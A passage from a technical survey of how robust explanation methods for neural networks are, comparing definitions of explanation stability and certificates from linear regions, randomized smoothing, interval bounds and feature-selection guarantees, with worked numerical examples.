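The last row shows why chaining fails when a definition includes the same-class restriction. Dogs occupy two regions that are 2 apart, so no dog in one region is within δ = 1 of a dog in the other. Within each region the explanation never changes, and the local same-class Lipschitz limit holds with K = 1. But the inputs 0 and 2 are both dogs, and their explanations differ by 10. The same-class limit without the local restriction allows a difference of only 2. The steps from 0 to 2 pass through cats, and the definition exempts every step between classes.

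If each class occupied one convex region, every point on the straight line between two inputs classified as dogs would also be classified as a dog, and chaining would work again. Class regions are convex for classifiers that pick the largest of several linear scores, but not necessarily for deep networks.

Even with a single class, similarity between nearby inputs' explanations doesn't guarantee the same similarity between distant ones, because small permitted changes add up. After $n$ steps the explanation may have moved by $n\varepsilon$. Local similarity everywhere still gives a Lipschitz bound for distant inputs. Two inputs at a distance $D$ are $D/\delta$ steps apart, rounded up, so if $D > \delta$ their explanations differ by less than $(2\varepsilon/\delta)D$. The explanations of closer inputs may still differ by up to $\varepsilon$, however close the inputs are.

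### Robust around one input, or around every input

Being robust everywhere means being robust around every input with the same K, δ and ε. A guarantee around one input is much weaker because it covers only pairs that include that input.

A local Lipschitz limit around one input does not bound how much the explanation changes farther away. For instance, suppose the explanation is 0 for inputs between −1 and 1 and 10 for all others. The limit then holds around the input 0 with δ = 1 and any K, but the explanations of 0 and 2 differ by 10. Chaining short steps from 0 to 2 would require a guarantee around the inputs in between, and there is none around 1.

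Similarity around one input limits how far apart its neighbours' explanations can be. If two explanations are each within ε of $h(x)$, the triangle inequality puts them within 2ε of each other. Noppel and Wressnegger use this to show that unrestricted similarity around a single input implies unrestricted similarity everywhere with twice the tolerance. For top-k overlap, two neighbours that each share 80% of their top features with $x$ share at least 60% with each other. Cosine distance can more than double. If *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* guarantees a cosine of at least 0.9 with the explanation at $x$, each neighbour's explanation is within about 26 degrees of it. Two neighbours' explanations can then be 52 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.62, which raises the cosine distance from 0.1 to 0.38.

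The Lipschitz limit around $x$ does not bound the ratio of explanation distance to input distance between two neighbours of $x$. Suppose K is 1 and two neighbours are both 0.1 from $x$ but only 0.001 from each other. Their explanations may lie 0.1 from $h(x)$ in opposite directions, so they can differ by 0.2, which is 200 times the distance between the inputs.

In Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's definition of local stability, both δ and K can depend on the input. The explanation $h(x) = x^2$ satisfies this definition at every input, since the ratio around an input $x_0$ stays below $2|x_0| + \delta$. But the ratio grows without limit as $|x_0|$ does, so no single K works for all inputs. A single K may not exist even when the inputs are restricted to a bounded range. The function $x^2\sin(1/x^2)$, set to 0 at zero, has a bounded ratio around every input between −1 and 1, but these ratios have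 no common upper limit for inputs near zero.

Chaining weakens their argument for a local definition, that distant inputs need not have similar explanations. On a convex space, if the same K and δ apply to all inputs, the local limit is equivalent to the unrestricted one. Their definition is weaker only because it lets K and δ vary from input to input.

A common radius can be impossible even when K and ε stay the same. Suppose an input has two features between 0 and 1, and the model labels it a cat if

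$$|x_2 - 0.5| \le 0.1\,x_1$$

and a dog otherwise. The cats form a wedge that is 0.2 wide at the right edge of the input space and narrows to a single point at the left edge. It separates the dogs above from the dogs below. The explanation is 0 for every dog above the wedge, 1 for every dog below it and 0.5 for every cat.

Each dog is some distance from the nearest dog on the other side. All other dogs within that distance have the same explanation, so even local same-class equality holds around every input if the radius is chosen separately for each one. But the distance shrinks towards zero near the tip. At $x_1 = 0.001$, two dogs on opposite sides can be little more than 0.0002 apart, and their explanations are 0 and 1. Any single radius used for all inputs would include such a pair, so no common δ exists for ε below 1.

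Dombrowski and colleagues' theorem on gradients has this problem, since it requires the surface of constant score near an input to be in one piece. A suitable radius exists around each input, but Noppel points out that there may be no single radius that suits every input, which earlier work had overlooked. He describes the obstacle as an upper limit on the radius at one point and a lower limit at another. The upper limit alone is enough to rule out a shared radius, because it can shrink to zero as the point moves towards the tip of a wedge.

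Any finite list of test images has a common radius, the smallest of their individual radii, but an image outside the list may require a smaller one.

### Definitions too strict to use

Noppel and Wressnegger set aside three of the twelve definitions as too strict to use in practice. Unrestricted equality requires the same heatmap for every input, and unrestricted similarity requires nearly the same one. Same-class equality allows only one heatmap per class.

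Local equality and same-class similarity belong in the same group when they have to hold everywhere. On any connected space, local equality is then the same as unrestricted equality. Same-class similarity requires the heatmaps for all photographs of dogs to be within ε of each other, wherever the dog stands. If one heatmap marks only the left half of the image, another marks only the right half, and both have length 1, they are 1.41 apart. ε must then be at least 1.41, which permits almost any change.

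Local same-class equality is only slightly more lenient. It requires a single explanation throughout each connected region of a class, so a system violates it if the heatmap moves with a dog that shifts gradually across a photograph while the classification stays "dog". This leaves the Lipschitz limit, local similarity and local same-class similarity as requirements on a whole system. The equality definitions are still useful around individual inputs.

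### Text

Noppel and Wressnegger warn that their two chaining results need not apply to categorical or discrete features. Words, for example, can't be blended the way pixels can. A common measure for text is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two texts of equal length have different words. Under this measure, no text lies halfway between two that differ in one word.

Chaining still works under this distance if δ is at least 1 and every sequence of words counts as an input. "The film was good" and "this movie was great" differ in three words, so replacing them one at a time takes three steps of length 1. If no single replacement changes the explanation by more than 0.2, the three together change it by at most 0.6. The proof requires only that the step lengths add up to the distance between the texts. If no single replacement changes the explanation at all, all texts of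 the same length have the same explanation.

If only grammatical sentences count, some intermediate texts in the chain may be excluded. "He runs" and "they run" differ in two words, and replacing either word first gives an ungrammatical sentence. A definition with δ = 1 then doesn't cover this pair. A definition with a radius below 1 covers no pair of different texts.

The difference between similarity and the Lipschitz limit also mostly disappears for texts. Two different texts are always at least 1 apart, so a change of at most ε is also at most ε times the distance. Similarity therefore implies the Lipschitz limit with K = ε, an implication that fails for images. With δ = 1, the two local definitions are identical for K = ε, and both extend by chaining to all texts of the same length. Under the same-class restriction, chaining fails here too if an intermediate text has another class.

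### Average stability

The table omits the averages that researchers estimate from random noise, because all twelve definitions concern the worst case. A bound on the average is weaker than local similarity. If no input within δ changes the explanation by more than ε, then noise that stays within δ can't change it by more than ε on average. Gaussian noise sometimes exceeds any radius, so the bound must also account for noise that falls outside δ. For example, if the noise leaves the radius 1% of the time, ε is 0.1 and normalised explanations are at most 2 apart, the average change is at most 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 2 = 0.119.

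In the other direction, a small average change limits how often large changes occur. Suppose the average change is 0.02, and let $p$ be the share of noise samples that change the explanation by more than 0.2. Those samples contribute at least $0.2p$ to the average, so $p$ is at most 10%. In general, by Markov's inequality, if the average change is $a$, at most a share $a/\varepsilon$ of the samples change the explanation by more than $\varepsilon$.

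A bound on the average change does not limit the change for the worst sample. If one noise sample in a million replaces the explanation with its exact opposite, a change of 2, the average rises by only 0.000002.

This holds for an average measured around one input. An average that is small around every input is a much stronger condition, and it does imply a worst-case limit. Suppose that noise drawn uniformly from a ball of fixed radius changes the explanation by at most $a$ on average, whichever input is at the centre. Take two inputs whose balls overlap in a share $q$ of their volume. Averaged over the points in the overlap, the explanation differs from $h(x)$ by at most $a/q$, and from $h(x')$ by at most $a/q$. By the triangle inequality,

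$$\|h(x) - h(x')\| \le \frac{2a}{q}$$

If each input is a single number and noise shifts it by up to 0.1 in either direction, two inputs 0.1 apart have an overlap of one half. If $a$ is 0.02, their explanations always differ by at most 0.08.

An evaluator can seldom use this result. It requires the average around the attacker's image as well as around the original, and nobody has tested the image that the attacker will choose. The result also weakens quickly in high dimensions. For an input of 150,528 numbers, two balls share half their volume only if their centres are less than about 1/290 of the radius apart.

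### Resistance to one chosen target

A developer may care only whether an attacker can produce one particular explanation, such as a heatmap that marks healthy tissue. Let $h^t$ be this target, and suppose the attack succeeds if the explanation comes within τ of it. Local similarity rules this out if the target is far enough away. An attacker who can move the explanation by at most ε from $h(x)$ remains at least $d_E(h(x), h^t) - \varepsilon$ from the target, so the attack fails whenever

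$$d_E(h(x), h^t) > \varepsilon + \tau$$

If an attack can move an explanation by at most ε = 0.3, and the attacker's target is 1.2 away from the original explanation, the attacker can get no closer to the target than 0.9. An attacker who has to match the target exactly will fail whenever the target is more than ε away. A local Lipschitz bound gives the same protection with Kδ in place of ε, where K is the Lipschitz constant and δ is the largest allowed change to the input.

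Resistance to one target doesn't imply similarity. Suppose a tiny change to the input turns the explanation from (1, 0) into (0, 1), and no change within δ produces any other explanation. The system then resists the exact target (−1, 0), although its explanation can move by 1.41. Similarity is equivalent to resistance to every exact target more than ε away, because an attacker could choose any explanation they can produce as the target.

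Average stability and resistance to a target are separate properties, and neither implies the other. A rare noise sample can produce the target exactly but barely affect the average. In the example with (1, 0) and (0, 1), half of all noise samples might switch the explanation, making the average change 0.71, without any of them producing the target (−1, 0).

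## Certificates that an explanation cannot change by more than a stated amount

A proof that one definition implies another is useful only if someone can show that a real system meets the stronger one. A certificate shows this for a single input, with a computed proof that no change of size δ or less can move the explanation by more than ε. Some certificates hold with certainty, while others rely on random samples and hold with a stated probability, such as 95%. The remaining 5% is the chance of an unrepresentative sample, and an attacker can't increase it by searching harder within the radius δ.

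An attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case change in an explanation, and a certificate gives an upper bound. If the best known attack moves an explanation by 0.2 and a certificate guarantees that it can move by at most 0.5, the true worst case is between 0.2 and 0.5. Failing to certify an explanation doesn't prove that an attack exists, because the certification method may be too coarse.

The certificate still helps if an attacker altered the image before the user received it. As long as the change was at most δ, the original image lies within δ of the received one, so their explanations differ by at most ε.

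### Regions where a ReLU network is linear

The gradient of a ReLU network stays constant as long as no neuron switches on or off. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* computes the distance from an input to the nearest point where a neuron switches, which certifies that the gradient is constant within that distance.

Let $a_j(x)$ be the value of neuron $j$ before the ReLU. Until something switches, $a_j$ is linear in the input, so the points where it reaches zero form a flat surface. The distance from $x$ to that surface is the neuron's value divided by the length of its gradient. The certified radius is the smallest such distance over all hidden neurons:

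$$\delta(x) = \min_j \frac{|a_j(x)|}{\|\nabla a_j(x)\|_2}$$

Suppose one neuron has the value 0.5 and the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5, and another has the value 0.2 and a gradient of length 1. The first switches at a distance of 0.1 and the second at 0.2, so the network's gradient can't change within 0.1. The same calculation works for neurons in deeper layers, because their formulas stay valid until the first switch.

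The result is local equality around the input, with ε = 0 and complete certainty. The certified radius can be smaller than the true one, since two neighbouring regions sometimes have the same gradient. The certificate covers only the plain gradient of a raw class score, not Integrated Gradients, which also uses inputs along a path that usually leaves the region. If the software explains whichever class the model predicts, the certificate also requires a check that the prediction doesn't change within the radius.

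The formula needs the gradient of every neuron, and finding these one neuron at a time takes a lot of computation. The method freezes each ReLU in its current state, which makes the network linear. It then feeds the network an all-zero input and, for each feature, an input with a 1 for that feature and 0 everywhere else. Subtracting the all-zero input's outputs from the outputs for each of the other inputs gives all the gradients at once. A handwritten digit from MNIST needs 785 such inputs. A colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels needs 268,204, which was too many without a cluster of graphics cards, so the tests on photographs used sampled gradients.

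For an ordinary four-layer network on MNIST, the median certified radius was 0.0006, and all 10,000 test digits lay in different linear regions. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the smallest change to a standard image file, one pixel by one of its 255 grey steps, has a length of 0.0039. The certificate for a typical digit therefore covers no other image that such a file could store.

Training can enlarge the regions by penalizing neurons that are close to switching or have steep gradients. This raised the median radius to 0.0092 with accuracy still at 98%, and to 0.0297 with accuracy at 97%. A radius of 0.0297 covers a change of one grey step in any 57 of the 784 pixels.

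### Certificates from averaging over noise

Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, gave up exact equality for a guarantee that works on large networks. They adapted randomised smoothing, a technique for certifying predictions, to explanations. They average an explanation method's scores, which must lie between 0 and 1, over Gaussian noise $z$ with standard deviation σ, as SmoothGrad does:

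$$p_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_z\, h_i(x+z)$$

The certificate follows from a limit on how far this average can fall when an attacker moves the input by a distance $r$. Suppose that feature $i$ has an average of 0.8. Of all the functions with that average, the one whose average would fall the most scores 1 up to a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's move and 0 beyond it. The boundary is 0.84σ from the centre of the noise, because a normal variable is less than 0.84 standard deviations above its mean 80% of the time. After the move, the boundary is only 0.84σ − r from the centre.

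Moving the noise makes some points more likely and others less likely, by an amount that depends only on how far along the attacker's path a point lies. Among functions that start with the same average, the average therefore falls most for the one whose zeros are at the points farthest along the path, where likelihood rises most.

Write Φ for the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value, so that Φ(0.84) = 0.8. The same argument limits how far the average of another feature $j$ can rise. For every $x'$ within $r$ of $x$,

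$$p_i(x') \ge \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_i(x)) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right) \qquad p_j(x') \le \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_j(x)) + \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

Feature $i$ stays ahead of feature $j$ as long as the first bound is no lower than the second, which means

$$r \le \frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(p_i(x)) - \Phi^{-1}(p_j(x))\right]$$

For averages of 0.8 and 0.3, the two values of $\Phi^{-1}$ are 0.84 and −0.52. Half their difference is 0.68, so the order holds for every change up to 0.68σ. At that distance, the first average may have fallen, and the second risen, to 0.56. With σ = 0.2, the certified radius is 0.137.

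A guarantee about the order of pairs of features also gives one for top-k overlap. Suppose k is 10 and we want at least eight of the top ten features to stay in the top ten. Certifying that the 8th feature stays ahead of the 13th is enough, because each of the first eight then stays ahead of every feature from the 13th down. If any of those lower features enters the top ten, the first eight are still ahead of it, so they are in the top ten too. Otherwise only the 11th and 12th features can enter, and they displace at most two of the original ten.

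Levine and colleagues state a slightly stricter condition, which compares the 8th feature with the 12th. The difference matters most when certifying that all ten features stay, because their condition then compares the 10th feature with itself and can never be met. Their proof still covers this case if the 10th feature is far enough ahead of the 11th.

### The cost of estimating the averages

Nobody can compute these averages exactly, so the method estimates them from $q$ noisy copies and allows for an error $c$ in each. For all $n$ estimates to be within $c$ of their true values with probability $P$, it is enough that

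$$c = \sqrt{\frac{\ln\!\big(2n/(1-P)\big)}{2q}}$$

For an image stored as 150,528 numbers and a probability of 95%, the 50 copies that SmoothGrad normally uses give an error of 0.395. The true averages in the example could then be 0.405 for feature $i$ and 0.695 for feature $j$, so even their current order is uncertain. With 8,192 copies, the error drops to 0.031 and the certified radius is 0.59σ, not much below the ideal 0.68σ. The certificate compares the estimated explanation at $x$ with the exact average at $x'$. An estimated explanation at $x'$ has its own sampling error, so it can differ slightly more from the one at $x$.

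Even 8,192 noisy copies gave almost no guarantee for ordinary SmoothGrad, so Levine and colleagues changed the explanation method. Their Sparsified SmoothGrad sets the top fraction $s$ of the scores in each copy to 1 and the rest to 0, then averages over the copies. A feature's average is the fraction of copies in which its score was in the top $s$.

This change also makes it possible to predict which features will get a useful guarantee. In each copy, the top $sn$ features score 1 and the rest score 0, so the averages add up to $sn$, and at most $2sn$ features can average one half or more. These are the features that rank in the top $sn$ in at least half of the copies. If the attacker's change is tiny compared with the noise and there are many samples, they can't fall much below rank $2sn$. For a change of 0.03 and σ = 0.2, the lowest rank they can fall to is about $2.6sn$ with exact averages.

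Levine and colleagues computed certificates for 64 ImageNet photographs on ResNet-50, with k set to 20% of the scores and a radius of 0.03. Sparsified SmoothGrad gave useful bounds, but a version of SmoothGrad that averages squared gradients never certified more than 0.023% of the top features.

They also found that training a model to resist attacks on its predictions did little to protect its explanations on MNIST, where the top-k overlap under attack was 58.5% with such training and 57.3% without it. Training against attacks on the explanation itself raised the overlap above 80% but provided no certificate.

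### A separate certificate for each pixel

A guaranteed overlap of 80% doesn't identify the pixels that will stay. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify each pixel separately. As in Sparsified SmoothGrad, every noisy copy marks the top K% of pixels as important and the rest as unimportant. If more than a share $t$ of the copies agree on a pixel, the method certifies it as important or unimportant, and otherwise it leaves the pixel grey. The radius is

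$$\delta = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(t)$$

The default settings are σ = 0.15 and $t$ = 0.75, which give a radius of 0.10. The method uses 100 noisy copies per image, and its certificates hold with 99.9% confidence.

The formula follows from the argument above, because a share above $t$ can't drop to one half within this radius. As printed, the theorem also states that the method would give the same answer at every nearby image. But a pixel with a share of 76% could fall to 51% after an attack. It would still be important in most copies, but it would turn grey because its share would be below the required 75%. An attacker within the radius can't turn an important pixel into an unimportant one, but may turn parts of the heatmap grey. With exact shares, only pixels above about 91% are sure to be certified again at every image within 0.10.

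Anani and colleagues tested 12 explanation methods on five ImageNet classifiers, including ResNet-152 and ViT-B/16, using 100 images. When the methods scored input pixels, RISE had the largest share of certified pixels, followed by layer-wise relevance propagation. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and the other gradient-based methods had almost none. All methods did better when they scored the coarse maps in the network's last spatial layer.

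Plain gradients had one of the highest shares in that layer because, on the convolutional networks, they produced nearly the same grid pattern for every image, and the method certified that pattern. In a test with four photographs joined in a grid, these gradients found the right photograph no better than chance.

The share of certified pixels can mislead even without such a pattern. Suppose an explanation method assigns random scores and K is 10%. Each pixel then falls in the bottom 90% in nine copies out of ten, which is above the 75% threshold. With enough samples, every pixel would be certified as unimportant, giving the random scores a perfect result. The share of pixels certified as important, together with a test of whether they lie in the right place, is more informative.

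Certifying an image requires 100 runs of the explanation method. RISE used 6,000 random masks per run, so it would need 600,000 queries to the model per image. A stricter threshold needs more runs. When Anani and colleagues raised $t$ to 0.95, the share of certified pixels fell to zero for all methods, because 100 copies are too few to certify any pixel at that threshold. If a pixel's true share were exactly 95%, all 100 copies would agree with a probability of 0.6%, but a confidence of 99.9% allows at most 0.1%. Certifying a pixel would take at least 135 copies, even if they all agreed.

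### Certifying circuits against changes to the data

The same voting scheme also works for circuits, another kind of explanation. A circuit is a small part of a network that is responsible for one behaviour, such as recognising crocodiles. Researchers find it by running a search on a set of example images, and swapping a few of these can change the result. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) certifies which neurons or connections belong to the circuit. The certificate holds for up to a stated number of added, removed or replaced examples, rather than within a radius around an input.

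The method repeats the search many times, each time deleting every example with probability $d$, and certifies a component if more than a share $t$ of the searches agree on it. Suppose that two sets differ by $r$ edits. With probability $d^r$, the deletions remove everything that differs, and both searches see the same examples. The shares for the two sets can therefore differ by at most $1 - d^r$. The majority stays the same if

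$$t - (1 - d^r) \ge \tfrac12, \quad\text{or}\quad r \le \frac{\log(1.5 - t)}{\log d}$$

With $t$ = 0.95 and $d$ = 0.9, the certificate covers five edits, but each search uses only about a tenth of the examples. If each search uses half of them, the certificate doesn't cover even one edit. As with pixels, the guarantee applies to the majority, and a repeated search on the edited set might leave the component undecided.

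The tests covered three image classifiers (ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ViT-B/16) and the language model GPT-2 Small. The certified circuits had up to 80% fewer components and up to 56% higher accuracy than uncertified ones. This is evidence that the unstable components often reflected the particular examples rather than the concept.

### Bounding the gradient over a box of inputs

Sampling leaves a small chance of error, which *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (Wicker, Heo and colleagues, 2022) avoids by computing with intervals instead of single numbers. Each input value becomes a range, such as 0.9 to 1.1. The method passes these ranges forward through the network to get a range for each neuron's value, and from that a range for its slope. It then passes the slope ranges backward to get a range for every entry of the gradient.

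Take two inputs that both lie between 0.9 and 1.1, and the score

$$s(x) = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2) + \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2)$$

The first neuron's value lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so its slope may be anything from 0 to 1. The second neuron's value lies between 1.8 and 2.2, so its slope is 1. The gradient's first entry is therefore between 1 and 2, and its second entry is between 0 and 1.

These ranges contain every gradient an attacker can produce, but also some that no attacker can. The only possible gradients here are (1, 1) and (2, 0), because one neuron controls both entries. Interval arithmetic treats the entries as independent, so it also allows (2, 1) and (1, 0). Such errors build up from layer to layer and can make the ranges too wide to be useful.

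The ranges certify that the gradients at any two inputs in the box are similar, not just the gradients at $x$ and each of its neighbours. They can also rule out a particular target. For example, the point within the ranges nearest to the target gradient (0, 1) is (1, 1), so no attack within the box can bring the gradient closer to the target than a distance of 1. The method assumes fully connected or convolutional layers and activation functions that never decrease. It takes about as much computation as four forward passes, far less than processing thousands of noisy copies.

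Because the ranges take little computation, developers can also train a network to keep them narrow. Wicker and colleagues add the ranges' total width to the training loss, which in the extreme produces a linear classifier. On MNIST, every increase of 0.01 in the training radius lowered accuracy by about 2%. For a small fully connected network, they could certify that no possible image would move the explanation into a corner of the picture.

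Networks for two collections of small medical images were trained with a radius of 0.01 per pixel value and tested with a radius of 0.025. Accuracy fell by 5% for skin images and 3% for chest X-rays. Only networks trained this way received useful certificates. An ordinary network for the chest X-rays resisted the attacks well but could not be certified, probably because the certification method is too loose.

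### Ranking thickness

*Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) measures the stability of rankings without a worst-case limit. It defines the thickness of a pair of features as the probability that their order stays the same for an input drawn at random near $x$. For the top k features, only pairs with one feature inside the top k and one outside matter. With 784 features and k = 50, that is 36,700 of the 306,936 pairs.

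The probability is hard to optimise, so the method replaces it with the average gap between the two scores. This average can stay high even when the two features sometimes swap order. If feature $i$ leads by 0.5 in 90% of cases and trails by 0.5 in the other 10%, its average lead is still 0.4. *Robust Ranking Explanations* (2023) proves bounds on thickness and trains networks to increase it. In tests on seven tabular, image and graph data sets, thickness was a good indicator of how stable the top features were.

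Despite the word "provable", thickness is a probability over random inputs, so it isn't a certificate against an attacker.

### Are the radii large enough?

The table compares the certificates for explanations of single predictions. Radii are in $L_2$ unless the table says otherwise.

| Source | What the certificate guarantees | Explanations covered | Largest test | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
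| *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* | Equality, with certainty | Plain gradients of ReLU networks | Four-layer network on MNIST | Median 0.0006, or 0.0092 after special training |
| Levine and colleagues | Minimum top-k overlap, with a stated probability | Smoothed version of any method with scores from 0 to 1 | ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 0.03 |
| Wicker and colleagues | A range for every gradient entry, with certainty | Plain gradients | Skin images stored as 2,352 numbers | 0.025 in $L_\infty$, after special training |
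| Anani and colleagues | Important pixels don't become unimportant, or the reverse, with 99.9% confidence | Smoothed version of any method | ResNet-152 and ViT-B/16 on ImageNet | 0.10 to 0.22 |

The interval method has the largest radius relative to the size of the image. It allows every pixel value to change at once by up to 0.025, which is about six grey steps. But the images are tiny, and the network needs special training.

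For photographs, the $L_2$ radii are much smaller than they look. The next table converts them for a colour image stored as 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1.

| Radius | Change allowed if spread over all the numbers | How many numbers may change by one grey step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.02 grey steps | 58 |
| 0.10 | 0.07 grey steps | 650 |
| 0.22 | 0.14 grey steps | 3,147 |

A change of one grey step in every number, which no viewer would notice, has a length of 1.52, far more than all three certified radii. The attacks by Ghorbani and colleagues allowed eight steps per number, which can add up to a length of 12.2, more than 50 times the largest certified radius. These certificates would not have covered a full-strength attack of the kind that started this research. They do limit how much an attacker can change the explanation by altering only a few numbers. A radius of 0.10, for example,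 covers a change of 25 grey steps in a single number.

Larger radii need more noise. To cover a change of one grey step in every number with the threshold at 75%, the pixel method would need σ = 2.3, more than twice the range from black to white. Raising the threshold to 99.9% lowers this to 0.49, but certification would then need at least 6,905 noisy copies, even if the vote were unanimous. An explanation can be stable well beyond its certified radius. Levine and colleagues' certificate appeared loose when they attacked the smoothed explanations with larger changes.

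### Which explanation the certificate covers

The smoothing certificates apply to the averaged explanation, not the original. A plain gradient can still jump at $x$ even if its average over noise is certified, so software can cite the certificate only if it displays the average. With σ = 0.15, the noise added to a photograph typically has a length of about 58, or 580 times the certified radius of 0.10. The certified heatmap therefore describes the model's behavior on very noisy photographs, where the model may be less accurate.

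Marking scores as 0 or 1 also removes information about how much higher the top features scored than the rest. The other two approaches certify the original gradient, but they gave useful radii only after training had changed the model. In practice, a developer who wants a useful certificate has to change either the explanation or the model.

Noise can change the predicted class, which complicates smoothing. If the explanation for each noisy copy of a dog photograph uses that copy's predicted class, the average may mix explanations of "dog" and "cat". Fixing the class as "dog" avoids the mixture, but the certificate then applies only to changes in the explanation of "dog". If the model classifies the attacker's image as "cat" and the software displays an explanation of "cat", the certificate doesn't cover that explanation.

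## Explanations that guarantee the prediction instead

Some researchers use the words "stable" and "robust" for a different property. They define an explanation as a short list of features that is guaranteed to be enough to keep the prediction the same while the other features vary. This property can be checked for a single explanation, without comparing the explanations of two inputs.

For example, a model might have two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1, and output "yes" if at least one of them is above 0.5. At the input (1, 1), $x_1$ alone is enough to guarantee the prediction, because as long as it stays at 1, the output is "yes" for any value of $x_2$.

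### Revealing more features

Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, test a selection of features by hiding all the others. Write $x_S$ for the input with the features in the set $S$ left as they are and the rest set to zero. The selection is consistent if $F(x_S) = F(x)$, so that the model gives the same class with only these features visible. It is stable if revealing more features never changes the class:

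$$F(x_T) = F(x_S) \quad\text{for every } T \supseteq S$$

Stability includes consistency, because $T$ can be the whole input. In one example that fails the stability test, a vision transformer still classified a photograph of a goldfish correctly from the quarter of the image that SHAP ranked highest, but classified it as an axolotl when one more patch was visible.

Selecting the whole input is always stable, so the guarantee is informative only for a small selection. The guarantee is also hard to check, because if an explanation selects 16 of an image's 64 patches, there are $2^{48}$ possible sets $T$, about 281 trillion. Xue and colleagues therefore certify two weaker properties. Incremental stability with radius $r$ covers the sets that add at most $r$ features to the selection, and decremental stability covers those that leave at most $r$ features hidden. If $r$ is at least half the number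 of unselected features, the two together cover every $T$.

Their method, multiplicative smoothing, averages the model's class probabilities over many copies of the input. In each copy, every feature stays visible with probability λ and is otherwise set to zero. Revealing one more feature makes a difference only in the copies where that feature stays visible, and there it changes a probability by at most 1. The average therefore changes by at most λ. After $r$ new features, the winning class has lost at most $\lambda r$ and its closest rival has gained at most $\lambda r$, so the prediction holds as long as

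$$r < \frac{p_1 - p_2}{2\lambda}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two highest averages. For incremental stability, the method computes them with only the selection visible, and for decremental stability with the whole input visible. The decremental result also requires the selection to be consistent, a condition missing from the printed theorem. Without it, an empty selection would qualify even if the model gave a blank image a different class.

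This certificate holds with certainty because Xue and colleagues compute the average exactly. They can do this because features need not be hidden independently of each other, which allows a scheme with only 64 possible patterns. But the certified radius can't exceed $1/(2\lambda)$, because the gap between two probabilities is at most 1. With λ = 1/4, that is two patches out of 64. The true radius is probably much larger, because when Xue and colleagues attacked 250 images, the prediction often held until the attack could change up to half of the patches.

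A smaller λ gives a larger radius but hides more of each image, which lowers accuracy. ResNet-50 lost much more accuracy than the image transformer and the text transformer. As with the smoothing certificates for attributions, the guarantee applies only to the smoothed model, so a developer has to use that less accurate model for predictions too.

### How often the prediction holds

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, drop the smoothing and ask how often the prediction holds. They rename incremental stability "hard stability", and define soft stability by the share of additions that leave the class unchanged:

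$$P_r = \Pr_T\big[F(x_T) = F(x_S)\big]$$

Here $T$ is drawn uniformly from the sets that add at most $r$ features to $S$. Hard stability with radius $r$ means $P_r = 1$.

The certification algorithm draws $N$ such sets, runs the model on each and reports the share that keep the class. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent samples can stray from its true value, this share is within $a$ of $P_r$ with probability at least $1-p$ if

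$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/p)}{2a^2}$$

For an error of 0.1 and a confidence of 90%, $N$ must be at least 149.8, so Jin and colleagues use 150 samples. If 143 of them keep the same class, the estimate is 0.95 and the true rate is at least 0.85 with 90% confidence. The number of samples doesn't depend on the size of the image or on the model.

When every sampled set keeps the class, Jin and colleagues' theorem guarantees that at most a small share of all the sets change it, which is weaker than the hard stability they also claim to certify. With 150 samples and 90% confidence, that share is 1.5%. In their tests, each image has 196 patches and the explanation selects 49, which leaves 147 to add. At a radius of 2, where at most two patches are added, there are 10,879 possible sets, so more than 160 of them could still change the prediction, and an attacker needs only one. Jin and colleagues acknowledge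 that their certificates are statistical and may be insufficient where the stakes are high. At this radius, a developer could get a certain answer by testing all 10,879 sets.

Larger radii are harder to interpret, because most sets that add at most $r$ features add nearly $r$ of them. With a radius of 10, about 93% of the samples add exactly ten patches. With a radius of 100, the samples add about 73 on average and hardly ever more than 92, so the limit has almost no effect. The rate can also rise with the radius. Suppose the prediction changes only when one particular patch is added alone. Then $P_1$ is 147/148, or 99.3%, and $P_2$ is 99.99%, although hard stability fails at both radii.

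Neither hard nor soft stability requires consistency, which means that the selection gives the same class as the full image. For example, a model might label a blank image "coral reef" and keep that label when any one patch of a turtle photograph becomes visible. An empty selection is then hard-stable with radius 1, even if the model labels the full photograph "turtle". A high stability rate therefore needs a separate check for consistency.

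The tests covered a vision transformer and two ResNets on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and the language model RoBERTa on 10,653 tweets, with each word or word fragment as a feature. For the vision models, LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than the gradient-based methods, and every method did better than a random selection. The methods' rates were harder to distinguish for RoBERTa. The sampled certificates remained informative at radii where multiplicative smoothing gave no guarantee, although they apply only to most additions, while smoothing's guarantees apply to all of them. On RoBERTa, smoothing was competitive at small radii, but only with λ = 1/8.

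Mild smoothing, with λ of at least 0.5, generally raised the stability rate with little loss of accuracy. Jin and colleagues prove that it raises a lower bound on the rate. A joint effect of $t$ features survives only if all $t$ stay visible, which happens with probability $\lambda^t$, so the smoothed model responds less to added features.

The proof has two gaps. It omits joint effects between an added feature and a selected one, and it treats the winning class's lead as fixed, even though smoothing also shrinks the lead. Suppose a model with two features gives "yes" a score of 1 when only the first is visible, 0.6 when both are, and 0 otherwise. It answers "yes" when the score is above 0.5, so adding the second feature to the first doesn't change the answer. After smoothing with λ = 0.6, the score is 0.6 for the first feature alone and 0.456 for both, so adding the second feature does change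 the answer. The experiments are evidence of an improvement, but the proof doesn't guarantee one.

### Holding features fixed within a radius

Hiding a feature tests just one alternative value for it. An abductive explanation covers a continuous range of values. It is a set of features $S$ such that

$$F(x') = F(x) \quad\text{for every } x' \text{ within } \delta \text{ of } x \text{ with } x'_i = x_i \text{ for all } i \in S$$

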